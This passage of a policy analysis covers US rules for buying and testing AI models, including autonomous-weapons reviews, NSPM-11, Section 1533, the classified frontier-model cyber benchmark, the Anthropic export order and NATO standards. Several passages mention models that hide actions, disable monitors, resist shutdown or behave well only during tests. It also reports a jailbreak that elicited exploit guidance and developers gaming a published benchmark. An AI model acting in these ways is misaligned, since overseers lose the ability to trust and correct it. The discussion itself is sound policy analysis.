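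The administration can reply that a precise rule would be worse, because a fixed list of approved answers would have the government decide which political claims are true, and developers would train their models on any published test. Broad wording also lets an agency treat a recruiting chatbot differently from a repair manual. These are good reasons for flexible tests, but not for leaving out the pass mark. An agency could publish its method and pass mark while keeping the questions secret.

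Critics also see the rule as a demand for a particular viewpoint. The executive order gives "DEI" as its example of a dogma and names no right-wing equivalent. Vought's restatement of the principle omits the DEI example, which makes it more neutral than the order it implements. But people still disagree about what counts as dogma. One official might regard a statement about racial discrimination in the army as a historical finding, and another might regard it as ideology.

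Constitutional law gives the government considerable but not unlimited freedom here. An agency can choose what its own chatbot should do, much as it can choose the contents of a training manual. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make groups fighting AIDS adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition reached beyond the programme being funded. That case concerned grants, so it is only a rough guide to purchasing. It suggests that a clause about the model an agency receives is on firmer legal ground than one that dictates what a developer's chatbot tells the public. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin similarly distinguished a customer's decisions from an attempt to govern an industry.

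Suppliers can decline a contract, which weakens the claim that the clauses compel speech. But after Anthropic's exclusion, a developer might adjust its model to avoid a similar dispute.

### Effects on civilian products

OpenAI and Anthropic published their political bias tests after the executive order and before M-26-04, so the order may have encouraged them. Neither company presented its test as a response to the order, and both had other reasons to test for bias. Customers across the political spectrum complain about slanted answers, and Anthropic wrote that it had trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024. The dates alone are weak evidence that a purchasing rule changed either company's public model.

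The clauses also make it easy for developers to limit any change to the government version of a model. GSA's March draft provided for tests of a system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a developer could add a neutrality instruction to that version and leave the public one alone. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that simply telling models to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived. Adding such an instruction takes almost no work where a government version already exists. A developer might find it just as easy to add the instruction everywhere, and even profitable if the public prefers neutral answers, but then it has a commercial reason to do so without any clause.

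Documentation is more likely to spread than a particular political balance. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, advises contractors to demand from developers the same documents and quality checks that the government demands from contractors. It adds that new state laws give even companies that sell nothing to the government a reason to be more transparent. That would make the effect of federal purchasing hard to isolate.

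Some of GSA's terms may also appeal to private buyers. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends copying GSA's combination of notice before a model changes, access to the replacement and tests run by the buyer. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' records could use such terms to check a new version before losing access to the old one. But this is one blogger's advice, and a hospital has much less bargaining power than GSA.

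## Pentagon testing rules for AI models

An agency can satisfy the "unbiased AI" rules by collecting documents, without testing the model. The Pentagon has separate rules on what it must test before troops use an AI system. These rules are strictest for weapons that choose their own targets and much vaguer for chatbots that summarise reports.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012. The latest public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a ship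 the crew picked.

The directive allows both kinds, but designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it by hand. Suppose a commander knows that every radar in a valley belongs to the enemy and sends a drone there for an hour to destroy any radar it finds. The drone picks each target, but the commander has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, which may be enough human judgment to satisfy the directive.

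The word "appropriate" is flexible on purpose. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has only seconds to fire, so it would be useless if a sailor had to approve each shot. But the directive sets no minimum level of human judgement that a tester could measure, so senior officials decide case by case whether a weapon allows enough.

### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon after early design work, before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops use it.

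| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows it | The weapon, its controls and the operators' training have demonstrated it |
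| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Unintended behaviour | The weapon is designed to stop or ask the operator if it cannot keep to the intended time and area | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct mistakes |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

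Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or military drones against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. A system that shoots down drones over a base would therefore usually need only the ordinary tests and approvals.

An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change so substantially that the first approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't define "substantially". That hardly matters for a missile whose software changes every few years, but a weapon built around a frontier model might get a new version every two months, and someone would have to decide each time whether the changes require new reviews.

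The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so most uses of a frontier model fall outside it. It covers a weapon that suggests targets to its operator, but it is less clear whether it covers a separate program that sends a list of targets to headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. An officer who approves 80 suggested targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, so the software may already have done most of the selection. Under CSIS's change, the Pentagon would have to test to weapons standards some models that it can now treat as office tools.

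### What the weapon tests must show

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must go through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), however the Pentagon buys it. Engineers verify that the weapon meets its specification and validate that it suits its purpose. They use developmental tests to find faults while they can still change the design. In operational tests, troops use the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who tries to defeat it.

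The testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, attack the weapon's software repeatedly, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. After any later change, they must check that the critical safety features still work. These last two duties conflict for a neural network, because further training to fix one behaviour can alter others, as the experiments on refusals showed. Even a quick correction may therefore take a long time to retest.

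The directive gives no maximum failure rate. It tells designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If the threshold for a weapon were one wrong target in 1,000 attacks, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a mistake to be 95% confident that it met the threshold. They could run that many only in simulation, which covers just the situations its designers thought of. A new version of the model would need another 3,000 attacks.

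### Waivers

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver provision does not mention the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive, so a weapon exempted from the reviews must still pass its tests. But the officials who would have reviewed it are then not required to check the results before it is fielded.

Congress has added some outside scrutiny. Since the FY2026 NDAA, the Pentagon has had to send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, even if it lasts three years instead of three months. The Pentagon must also report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved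 and deployed.

According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. People outside the department therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon, which would be the best evidence that they work.

### The overdue update

NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by early December, though it may have finished one without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees would probably know before the public.

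NSPM-11 gives few clues about what the update will contain. It must respect the chain of command, keep pace with AI and fit the memorandum's general policies, which call both for rigorous testing and for removing "unnecessary barriers" to deployment. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and warned that an enemy might deliberately cause accidents by manipulating weapons that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) proposes keeping the directive's basic definitions and updating them.

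The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. It aims to have a new command for drones and robots working by October 2027, according to a one-page memo of 30 November described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo's deadlines cover military careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander.

### Four qualities that NSPM-11 requires

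The main policy on AI in general is the "assurance" pillar of NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that requires national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement is much broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers chatbots as well as missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the memorandum's requirement for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance.

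AI safety researchers test for similar qualities, but they often worry about different failures.

| Quality | NSPM-11's meaning | A related test in AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How often the model invents facts or fails at a task |
| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it was not intended for | Whether jailbreaks, hidden instructions or unfamiliar inputs change its behaviour |
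| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives | Whether it really pursues those objectives, including when it believes nobody is watching |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it | Whether it hides its actions, disables a monitor or resists being shut down |

The overlap is greatest for robustness, where a military tester and a safety researcher could run the same attacks on a model. They would disagree most about steerability. NSPM-11's definition doesn't specify whose objectives the model should pursue, so a model that helped anyone do anything would score very well. When Claude refuses to help with mass surveillance, a Pentagon tester could record a steerability failure, while many safety researchers would count refusing a harmful request as a success.

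Researchers also worry that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If a model recognised every test, its results would give no evidence about how it acts in use, however many it passed. The definition of reliability does not rule this out, because "given conditions" could mean the conditions of the test. The four qualities also do not cover dangerous knowledge, so a model that could teach a novice to make nerve gas might have all four. A separate classified test covers one such danger, skill at cyberattacks.

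The memorandum also requires less testing than the list of qualities suggests. The sentence that requires TEVV covers reliability, along with confidentiality, integrity, availability and interoperability, which are mostly matters of security and engineering, but it omits the other three qualities. Elsewhere, NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research into technologies that would make AI robust, steerable and controllable, a sign that its drafters knew reliable methods for this do not yet exist.

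### The standard test methods due in October

NSPM-11 requires the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national security AI by 3 October 2026. The methods must include ways to verify that a system meets its requirements and to keep high-security systems in working order.

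The agencies must send the methods by the deadline to two White House officials, who review them before publication "where appropriate", and some may be classified. It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline or have published any of the methods. Developers can't prepare for a test they have never seen, so the methods' influence beyond the Pentagon's own purchases will depend largely on publication. The agencies could publish the method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as with tests for political bias.

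### Section 1533 and the 500-user threshold

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a second set of standards. It assigns the work to a team from across the department, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office signed the 2025 contracts with frontier developers.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
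|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name an organisation to lead on AI in each area of its work |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing AI models |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all "major" AI systems with the framework |

The framework must contain performance standards, testing procedures, requirements to document how developers built a model, and rules on security and ethics. The team must match the depth of an assessment to the risk of the use, as DO-178C does for aircraft software. This is the closest the Pentagon has come to a general rule on whether a model works. But Congress set no pass marks, and Basumallik and colleagues complain that it left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The section also does not require the Pentagon to stop using a system that performs badly.

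The timetable is slow for this technology. If a developer releases six models a year, about twelve will come out between the law's enactment and the deadline for the first assessments. Defense Secretary Hegseth wants each of them in use within 30 days of release. The framework must allow the Pentagon to accept other agencies' assessments, much as agencies reuse FedRAMP files, and doing so could save time.

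A system is "major" only if it supports military operations or the department's other work, has at least 500 users in the department each year, and is part of an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm. Systems still in research or testing do not count. A tool that 600 clerks use to process sensitive personnel files would probably qualify. The 500-user minimum would exclude a tool that helps 40 planners choose targets for air strikes, even though its mistakes could kill people.

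Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The number of users is a poor measure of danger, though it is easy to count and a threshold keeps the work manageable. Congress could also have classed as "major" any system that supports decisions about lethal force. The Pentagon can still assess smaller systems, and if it built the small targeting tool into a weapon, Directive 3000.09 would require tests regardless of the number of users.

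### What next year's defence bill might change

The House and Senate drafts of the FY2027 NDAA both address autonomous weapons, according to a July 2026 description by Basumallik and colleagues. The House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures that identify which commander or operator authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. These procedures would make it easier to hold someone responsible after a mistake, but they would not make mistakes less likely, as testing can.

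The Senate draft is much more detailed. It would write minimum standards into law, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could no longer drop them by rewriting its own directive. It is unclear from the draft whether the deputy secretary could still grant waivers. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The final law may differ from both drafts. Basumallik and colleagues also want Congress to consider standards for systems below the 500-user threshold.

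### Who is left to do the testing

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the tests that the army, navy and air force run on their own weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves the operational test plans for major weapons, judges whether the testing was rigorous enough and decides what data to collect once troops have the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He argued that this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year.

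The services still do most of the testing, so the number of tests need not fall by half. But the testing becomes less independent, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has good reasons to want it to pass. The cut also came just before Congress and the president gave the Pentagon several new testing duties, so the smaller office will probably have to examine fewer systems or examine them less closely.

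The office had already written guidance for AI in a 2024 manual, which requires the government to test a model on data independent of the contractor's training data, since a model tested on data it was trained on will appear better than it is. Independence is hard to guarantee for a frontier model because its developer may have trained it on much of the public internet and keeps the details secret. Testers would have to write new questions or use data that has never been public.

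Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service also decides for itself how much evidence is enough. Courtney imagines an air force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers could ignore the air force's results and start again. Some new tests would be necessary because the machines differ, but the services have not agreed on sample sizes or which statistical methods are valid.

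These checks also conflict with the 30-day target for new models. Courtney reports that security authorisation alone routinely takes three to six months. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Many of the Pentagon's testing rules are only policies, so the board might be able to waive them, but it cannot waive Section 1533, which is a statute.

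### Following an imaginary AI project through the rules

A project manager who wants to test a model properly must first find out what the rules require. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how easy that is on the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. On this pathway, officials first write strategies for purchasing, testing, security and support (the planning phase), and developers then deliver the software in short cycles (the execution phase).

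Lugo and Davis invented two projects, one for an AI system and one for conventional software. They divided each project into steps and followed it through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each step they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for eight needs that set AI apart, such as managing training data and noticing when a model's performance drifts. They also list 20 documents that a project manager might have to consult, from general instructions to guidance specific to AI.

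The rules consistently covered general cybersecurity and building software in separate modules. They gave little or no guidance on the quality of training data, tracing a model's origins, when to retrain it, and what to do when its performance declines. If the army trained a model to predict truck breakdowns using records from the desert and then sent the trucks to Alaska, the model might get steadily worse as the cold caused new kinds of fault. The project manager would find nothing in the core instructions about how large a decline should lead to retraining.

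Separate AI guidance fills some of these gaps, but it is scattered across documents that are not part of the pathway's required paperwork, so each office interprets it differently. Lugo and Davis recommend a special AI branch of the pathway and changes to the standard planning documents. Their study compares texts using a hypothetical project and does not observe real ones, where an experienced manager might do better than the rules require or a hurried one might do worse. Its list of documents also dates from November 2025, before Section 1533 and NSPM-11. The Section 1533 framework could fix much of the problem if officials put its tests into the documents that every project must write.

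### Use in civilian releases

There is no clear sign that any developer has adopted the Pentagon's tests for models it sells to civilians. Directive 3000.09 applies to the Pentagon's own offices, and its tests concern weapons. The Section 1533 framework is not due until June 2027. For now, the Pentagon is more likely to use developers' test results than developers are to adopt the Pentagon's tests, since it buys models they have already tested for commercial customers.

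NSPM-11 offers one way government testing could affect civilian products. It directs agencies to partner with willing companies to protect advanced AI, which may include joint red-team exercises. If government experts found that hidden instructions in a document could take control of a model, the developer would probably fix the shared model, because banks need that protection as much as armies do. The developer would have no such reason to change the shared model after a test of whether it carries out military orders, and any resulting change could stay in the military version.

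## The classified test for "covered frontier models"

The Pentagon's own testing rules apply to systems it plans to use. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, concerns frontier models that developers have built but not yet released, and only one danger, their skill at cyberattacks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking.

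In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same date, they had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models are covered after consulting White House and CISA officials.

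A developer with a model almost ready for release can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies that would use the model to find weaknesses in their own networks. The partners receive the model after this period, and the order sets no limit on how long they have it to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

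The order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This wording followed a dispute over an earlier draft. In May, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology figures reportedly objected by phone. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, notes that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

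Tillipman compares the designation to a risk label. It marks a model as capable enough to need special handling but doesn't certify that the model is safe. The label also doesn't depend on reliability, so a chatbot that often invents sources could avoid it if it were bad at hacking.

### The Commerce Department's earlier tests

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST within the Commerce Department, was already testing frontier models under public agreements with developers. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

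By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. That is a lot of testing for a voluntary programme, although it is not clear from the figure how often developers changed a model as a result. In March CAISI had also agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a White House fight over who should review models and how much the public should see. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI kept testing, but outsiders lost their main source of information about the government's findings.

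### Three ways to make a voluntary test compulsory

Tillipman argues that the order's denial that it imposes licensing can be sincere and still make little difference, because agencies can demand the test as customers. She expects this to happen through statute, formal executive action or the informal preferences of individual buyers. By December 2026 there was little public evidence that any of these had made the test a condition of sale.

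Congress could bar agencies from buying a frontier model whose developer had skipped the review, much as Section 508 requires them to buy accessible software. The main proposals take a different approach. According to Roll Call (2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to conduct mandatory reviews of advanced AI. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. If Congress regulated developers directly, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, it would not need purchasing rules to make them take part.

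The president could act without Congress by having the White House budget office tell agencies to put the test into contracts. NSPM-11, which he signed three days after the order, already directs agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. *Harden It or Ship It?*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Ward & Berry, contrasts this power with the order's voluntary review and predicts tougher contract terms and audit rights. But the review is part of the order, not NSPM-11, so it is unclear whether declining it would count as acting against NSPM-11's policies. No published government-wide clause appears to require participation, though one would be easy to write because it would only need to require proof that the developer took part.

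Informal preference is the most plausible of Tillipman's routes and the hardest to check. A contracting officer might have to choose between two equally good models, only one of which the government has reviewed. If the officer chose the unreviewed model and it later helped someone break into the agency's network, the officer would have to explain the choice. The officer could therefore favour the reviewed model without any written rule, and a developer that expected this would volunteer for review. The order also directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, which gives developers another reason to want the government's attention.

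Developers have behaved roughly as Tillipman predicted. OpenAI promised within days to give the government early access, and Anthropic praised the order. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described technology companies pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. But developers had other reasons to cooperate, and Tillipman notes two: companies inside the process could help write its terms, and joining a voluntary scheme is a good argument against a compulsory one. After 12 June they also had a more urgent reason, unrelated to contracts.

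### The export-control order against Anthropic

On that day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers. The department acted because of a jailbreak. According to the law firm Steptoe, the jailbreak made the model point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw.

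Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. CAISI tested Anthropic's new safety filter. This is the clearest case in 2026 of the government changing the safeguards on a model that civilians use, and the change did not come through procurement.

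The order's legal basis was weak. Export law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this rule fits a chatbot poorly, because the chatbot's future answers do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has taken the view that potential access to them is not a release. The administration could have put the models on a list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had withdrawn the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Because the order lasted only 18 days, courts had little time to test it.

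Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. The criticism is fair, but it also supports the benchmark Trump had ordered ten days earlier. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

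### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, which draws on reports by Quartz and Axios, puts the group at roughly 20 and describes officials clearing each one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The government maintained that OpenAI had not needed its approval.

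No known contract term required OpenAI to wait. It may have waited to protect its sales to the Pentagon, but it had also just seen a competitor's best models disappear from the market.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the government used | Role of purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Trump told agencies to end some AI suppliers' contracts | NSPM-11 | Direct |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An export-control order | None |
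| 26 June | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | A request | None on record |
| 1 July | Anthropic's models returned, with conditions | The lifting of the export-control order | None |
| 4 August | Leading developers agreed to the voluntary framework | Negotiation | A possible motive |

Export control is a much stronger threat than losing a contract. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, while its Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year. An order that shut down all its products for two days would cost it more revenue than losing the Pentagon contract for a year. The June order covered only two models, so the actual loss was smaller. But a developer that could easily afford to refuse a contract clause might still give in to a request from officials who could take its products off the market.

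The Center for American Progress article argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together created one in practice. Fortune (2026) likewise described an ad hoc licensing regime that officials denied having. The description fits Anthropic's case, in which the government decided whether the company could sell its models. OpenAI's case is less clear because outsiders don't know what would have happened if it had refused. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme that no statute authorized. Court review protects only a developer willing to sue, though, and one that sells to the government has a lot to lose by suing.

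### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time, and on 4 August it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order required the government to classify the benchmark but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that material being unclassified was no reason to share it with everybody.

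Most of what is known about the test comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers submit a version close to the one they will launch. During the review they keep the model in a secure environment, log access to it and limit their own employees' use. Limiting employees' use could be valuable for safety, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

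The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. Their developers avoid a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also weakens the scheme as a defence against hacking, since attackers can use a capable Chinese open-weight model that no American agency reviewed before its release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as its page by Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of them:

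- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority.
- 28 messages telling developers which partners could have early access to a covered model.

The earliest of those messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was finished.

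The government has a reasonable case for withholding the partners' names. They come from confidential customer lists, and they would show a thief seeking a powerful hacking model which companies had early copies. The case for withholding the framework is weaker. In August an official implied that it was unclassified, yet the October letter cited national security among the reasons for withholding it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) on the legal site Lawfare in October. It lists basic facts that were still unknown, such as which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

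### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benchmark consists of 100 simulated break-ins and that a model is covered if it succeeds at 60 or more. If the government published the tasks, a developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail them while keeping the rest of its hacking skill. Criminals might also learn from the published tasks. Tillipman acknowledges both the risk of gaming and the need to keep the test questions confidential.

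She also objects to hiding the standard. In the same example, a model with a long-run success rate of 55% on such tasks would reach 60 out of 100 by luck about 18% of the time. A developer that knew the threshold and its score could ask for a second run. Under the order, officials share assessments only "as appropriate", and nobody gets a right to challenge them in court. A company that lost a contract could protest against the visible terms of the purchase but probably not against the classified benchmark behind them.

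Publishing the threshold would carry some risk, because a developer could aim for a score of 59. But a developer without access to the tasks would have to guess how its model would score, so knowing the threshold would be of limited use.

Secrecy also keeps other buyers, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot, from adopting the standard. Section 508 and FedRAMP could spread to other buyers because their standards were public. The hospital may still benefit indirectly, since developers submit nearly the same model they are about to sell to everyone. If the review leads a developer to fix a weakness before launch, civilian customers get the fix too. In this way, the test can affect civilian products more directly than a contract clause on a military version can.

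Secrecy also favours companies already in the process. Before the August briefing, Semafor pointed out that a company that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published. A large developer can plan its launch around a 30-day review, but a small one might finish a model before learning that the review applies to it.

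### Tillipman's remedy

Tillipman would make CAISI responsible for a public standard and have the NSA supply classified details about threats in a confidential annex. The government would publish a common method but keep the test questions secret. It would also accredit outside assessors, who would test models in secure facilities under the same rules. An agency, a competitor or a court could then find out what "covered" means without learning how to attack a network.

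Her plan uses outside assessors because a single office with early access to every powerful model would be an obvious target for spies, and the companies it tests might gain too much influence over it. But spreading the tests among several assessors creates more places from which someone could steal an unreleased model. The developer could keep the model on its own servers and let assessors connect to it, though the developer might then see the secret test questions. Good assessors may also be scarce, as they were for CMMC, and judging a frontier model's hacking ability takes rarer skills than checking a contractor's password rules.

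A public standard would also be easier for agencies to write into contracts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who already sees a "de facto licensing regime" in the framework, would presumably think this made it worse. Another article in Just Security, by contrast, calls the benchmark a sturdy foundation and criticises the administration for not making the review binding. Tillipman's proposal is compatible with either a voluntary or a compulsory test, because it concerns who sets the standard and who can see it.

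The NSA's advantage is its knowledge of how foreign hackers operate, much of which it could share with CAISI in a confidential annex. CAISI is politically weak. Tillipman concedes that it lacks money and a firm basis in law, and officials were able to stop its public reports with an instruction. They could do the same to a public standard unless Congress required CAISI to publish it.

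## NATO standardization agreements

The American benchmark for frontier models applies only in the United States. NATO's 32 members use standardization agreements, or STANAGs, to agree to apply shared standards so that their forces can work together. These agreements cover subjects such as fuel, ammunition and the airworthiness of drones. NATO cannot force members to adopt them, but a supplier that wants to sell to many allied armies has good reason to follow them.

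### How members make a STANAG

The agreement can be short, since it is a covering document for a longer technical standard, which NATO may have written or borrowed. A directive sets out the procedure (NATO, 2022).

Work on a standard can start from the top, for example when the allies' leaders order one at a summit. The committees below them cannot then reject the need for it. Otherwise, any interested party can propose a standard on a form that describes the problem, its effect on joint operations, a possible solution and the urgency. NATO then asks its members whether they see the same need and would assign staff to meet it. If they would not, the proposal ends.

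A committee then gives the job to a working group of national experts, which must look for an existing standard before it writes anything. The group should generally prefer a civil standard to a military one. If nothing suitable exists, it considers changing an old NATO standard, then writing a new one with a civil standards body, and drafts one alone only as a last resort.

Each government studies the draft, then ratifies it, refuses to ratify it, or declines to take part. A government that ratifies promises to implement the standard, now or later, and can record exceptions, called reservations. For example, if a standard required every drone to carry a certain radio, a country whose older drones had no room for one could ratify it for new drones only.

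The committee sets the conditions for issuing a STANAG in advance, and these need not include ratification by every member. Once the replies meet those conditions and no member has objected, NATO's standardization office asks members one last time for their consent, which it assumes if they don't reply within ten working days. An objection sends the document back to the committee. A single government can therefore delay a standard for every member, or let it pass and ignore it.

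The standard in a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG) affects suppliers only after a government puts it into its own specifications and purchasing programmes. Governments report their own progress and can change their answers at any time, and NATO's committees can do little more than encourage them to implement the standard. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO* describes members trying to implement the agreements according to their national priorities. NATO's own agencies and headquarters have less choice, since they must implement the standards relevant to them without ratifying them.

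NATO's standardization rules make it harder to write a STANAG on AI safety. NATO reserves STANAGs for standards that help forces work together, and puts other useful practices for equipment into recommendations, which members may ignore. A test of how often a chatbot invents sources would probably become a recommendation, unless its drafters could show that one army needs the result before it can trust another's intelligence summaries. Speed is another problem, because NATO may go five years between reviews of a standard, while a frontier developer may release several models in one year. NATO has a fast-track procedure for urgent needs, but it still requires that no member object.

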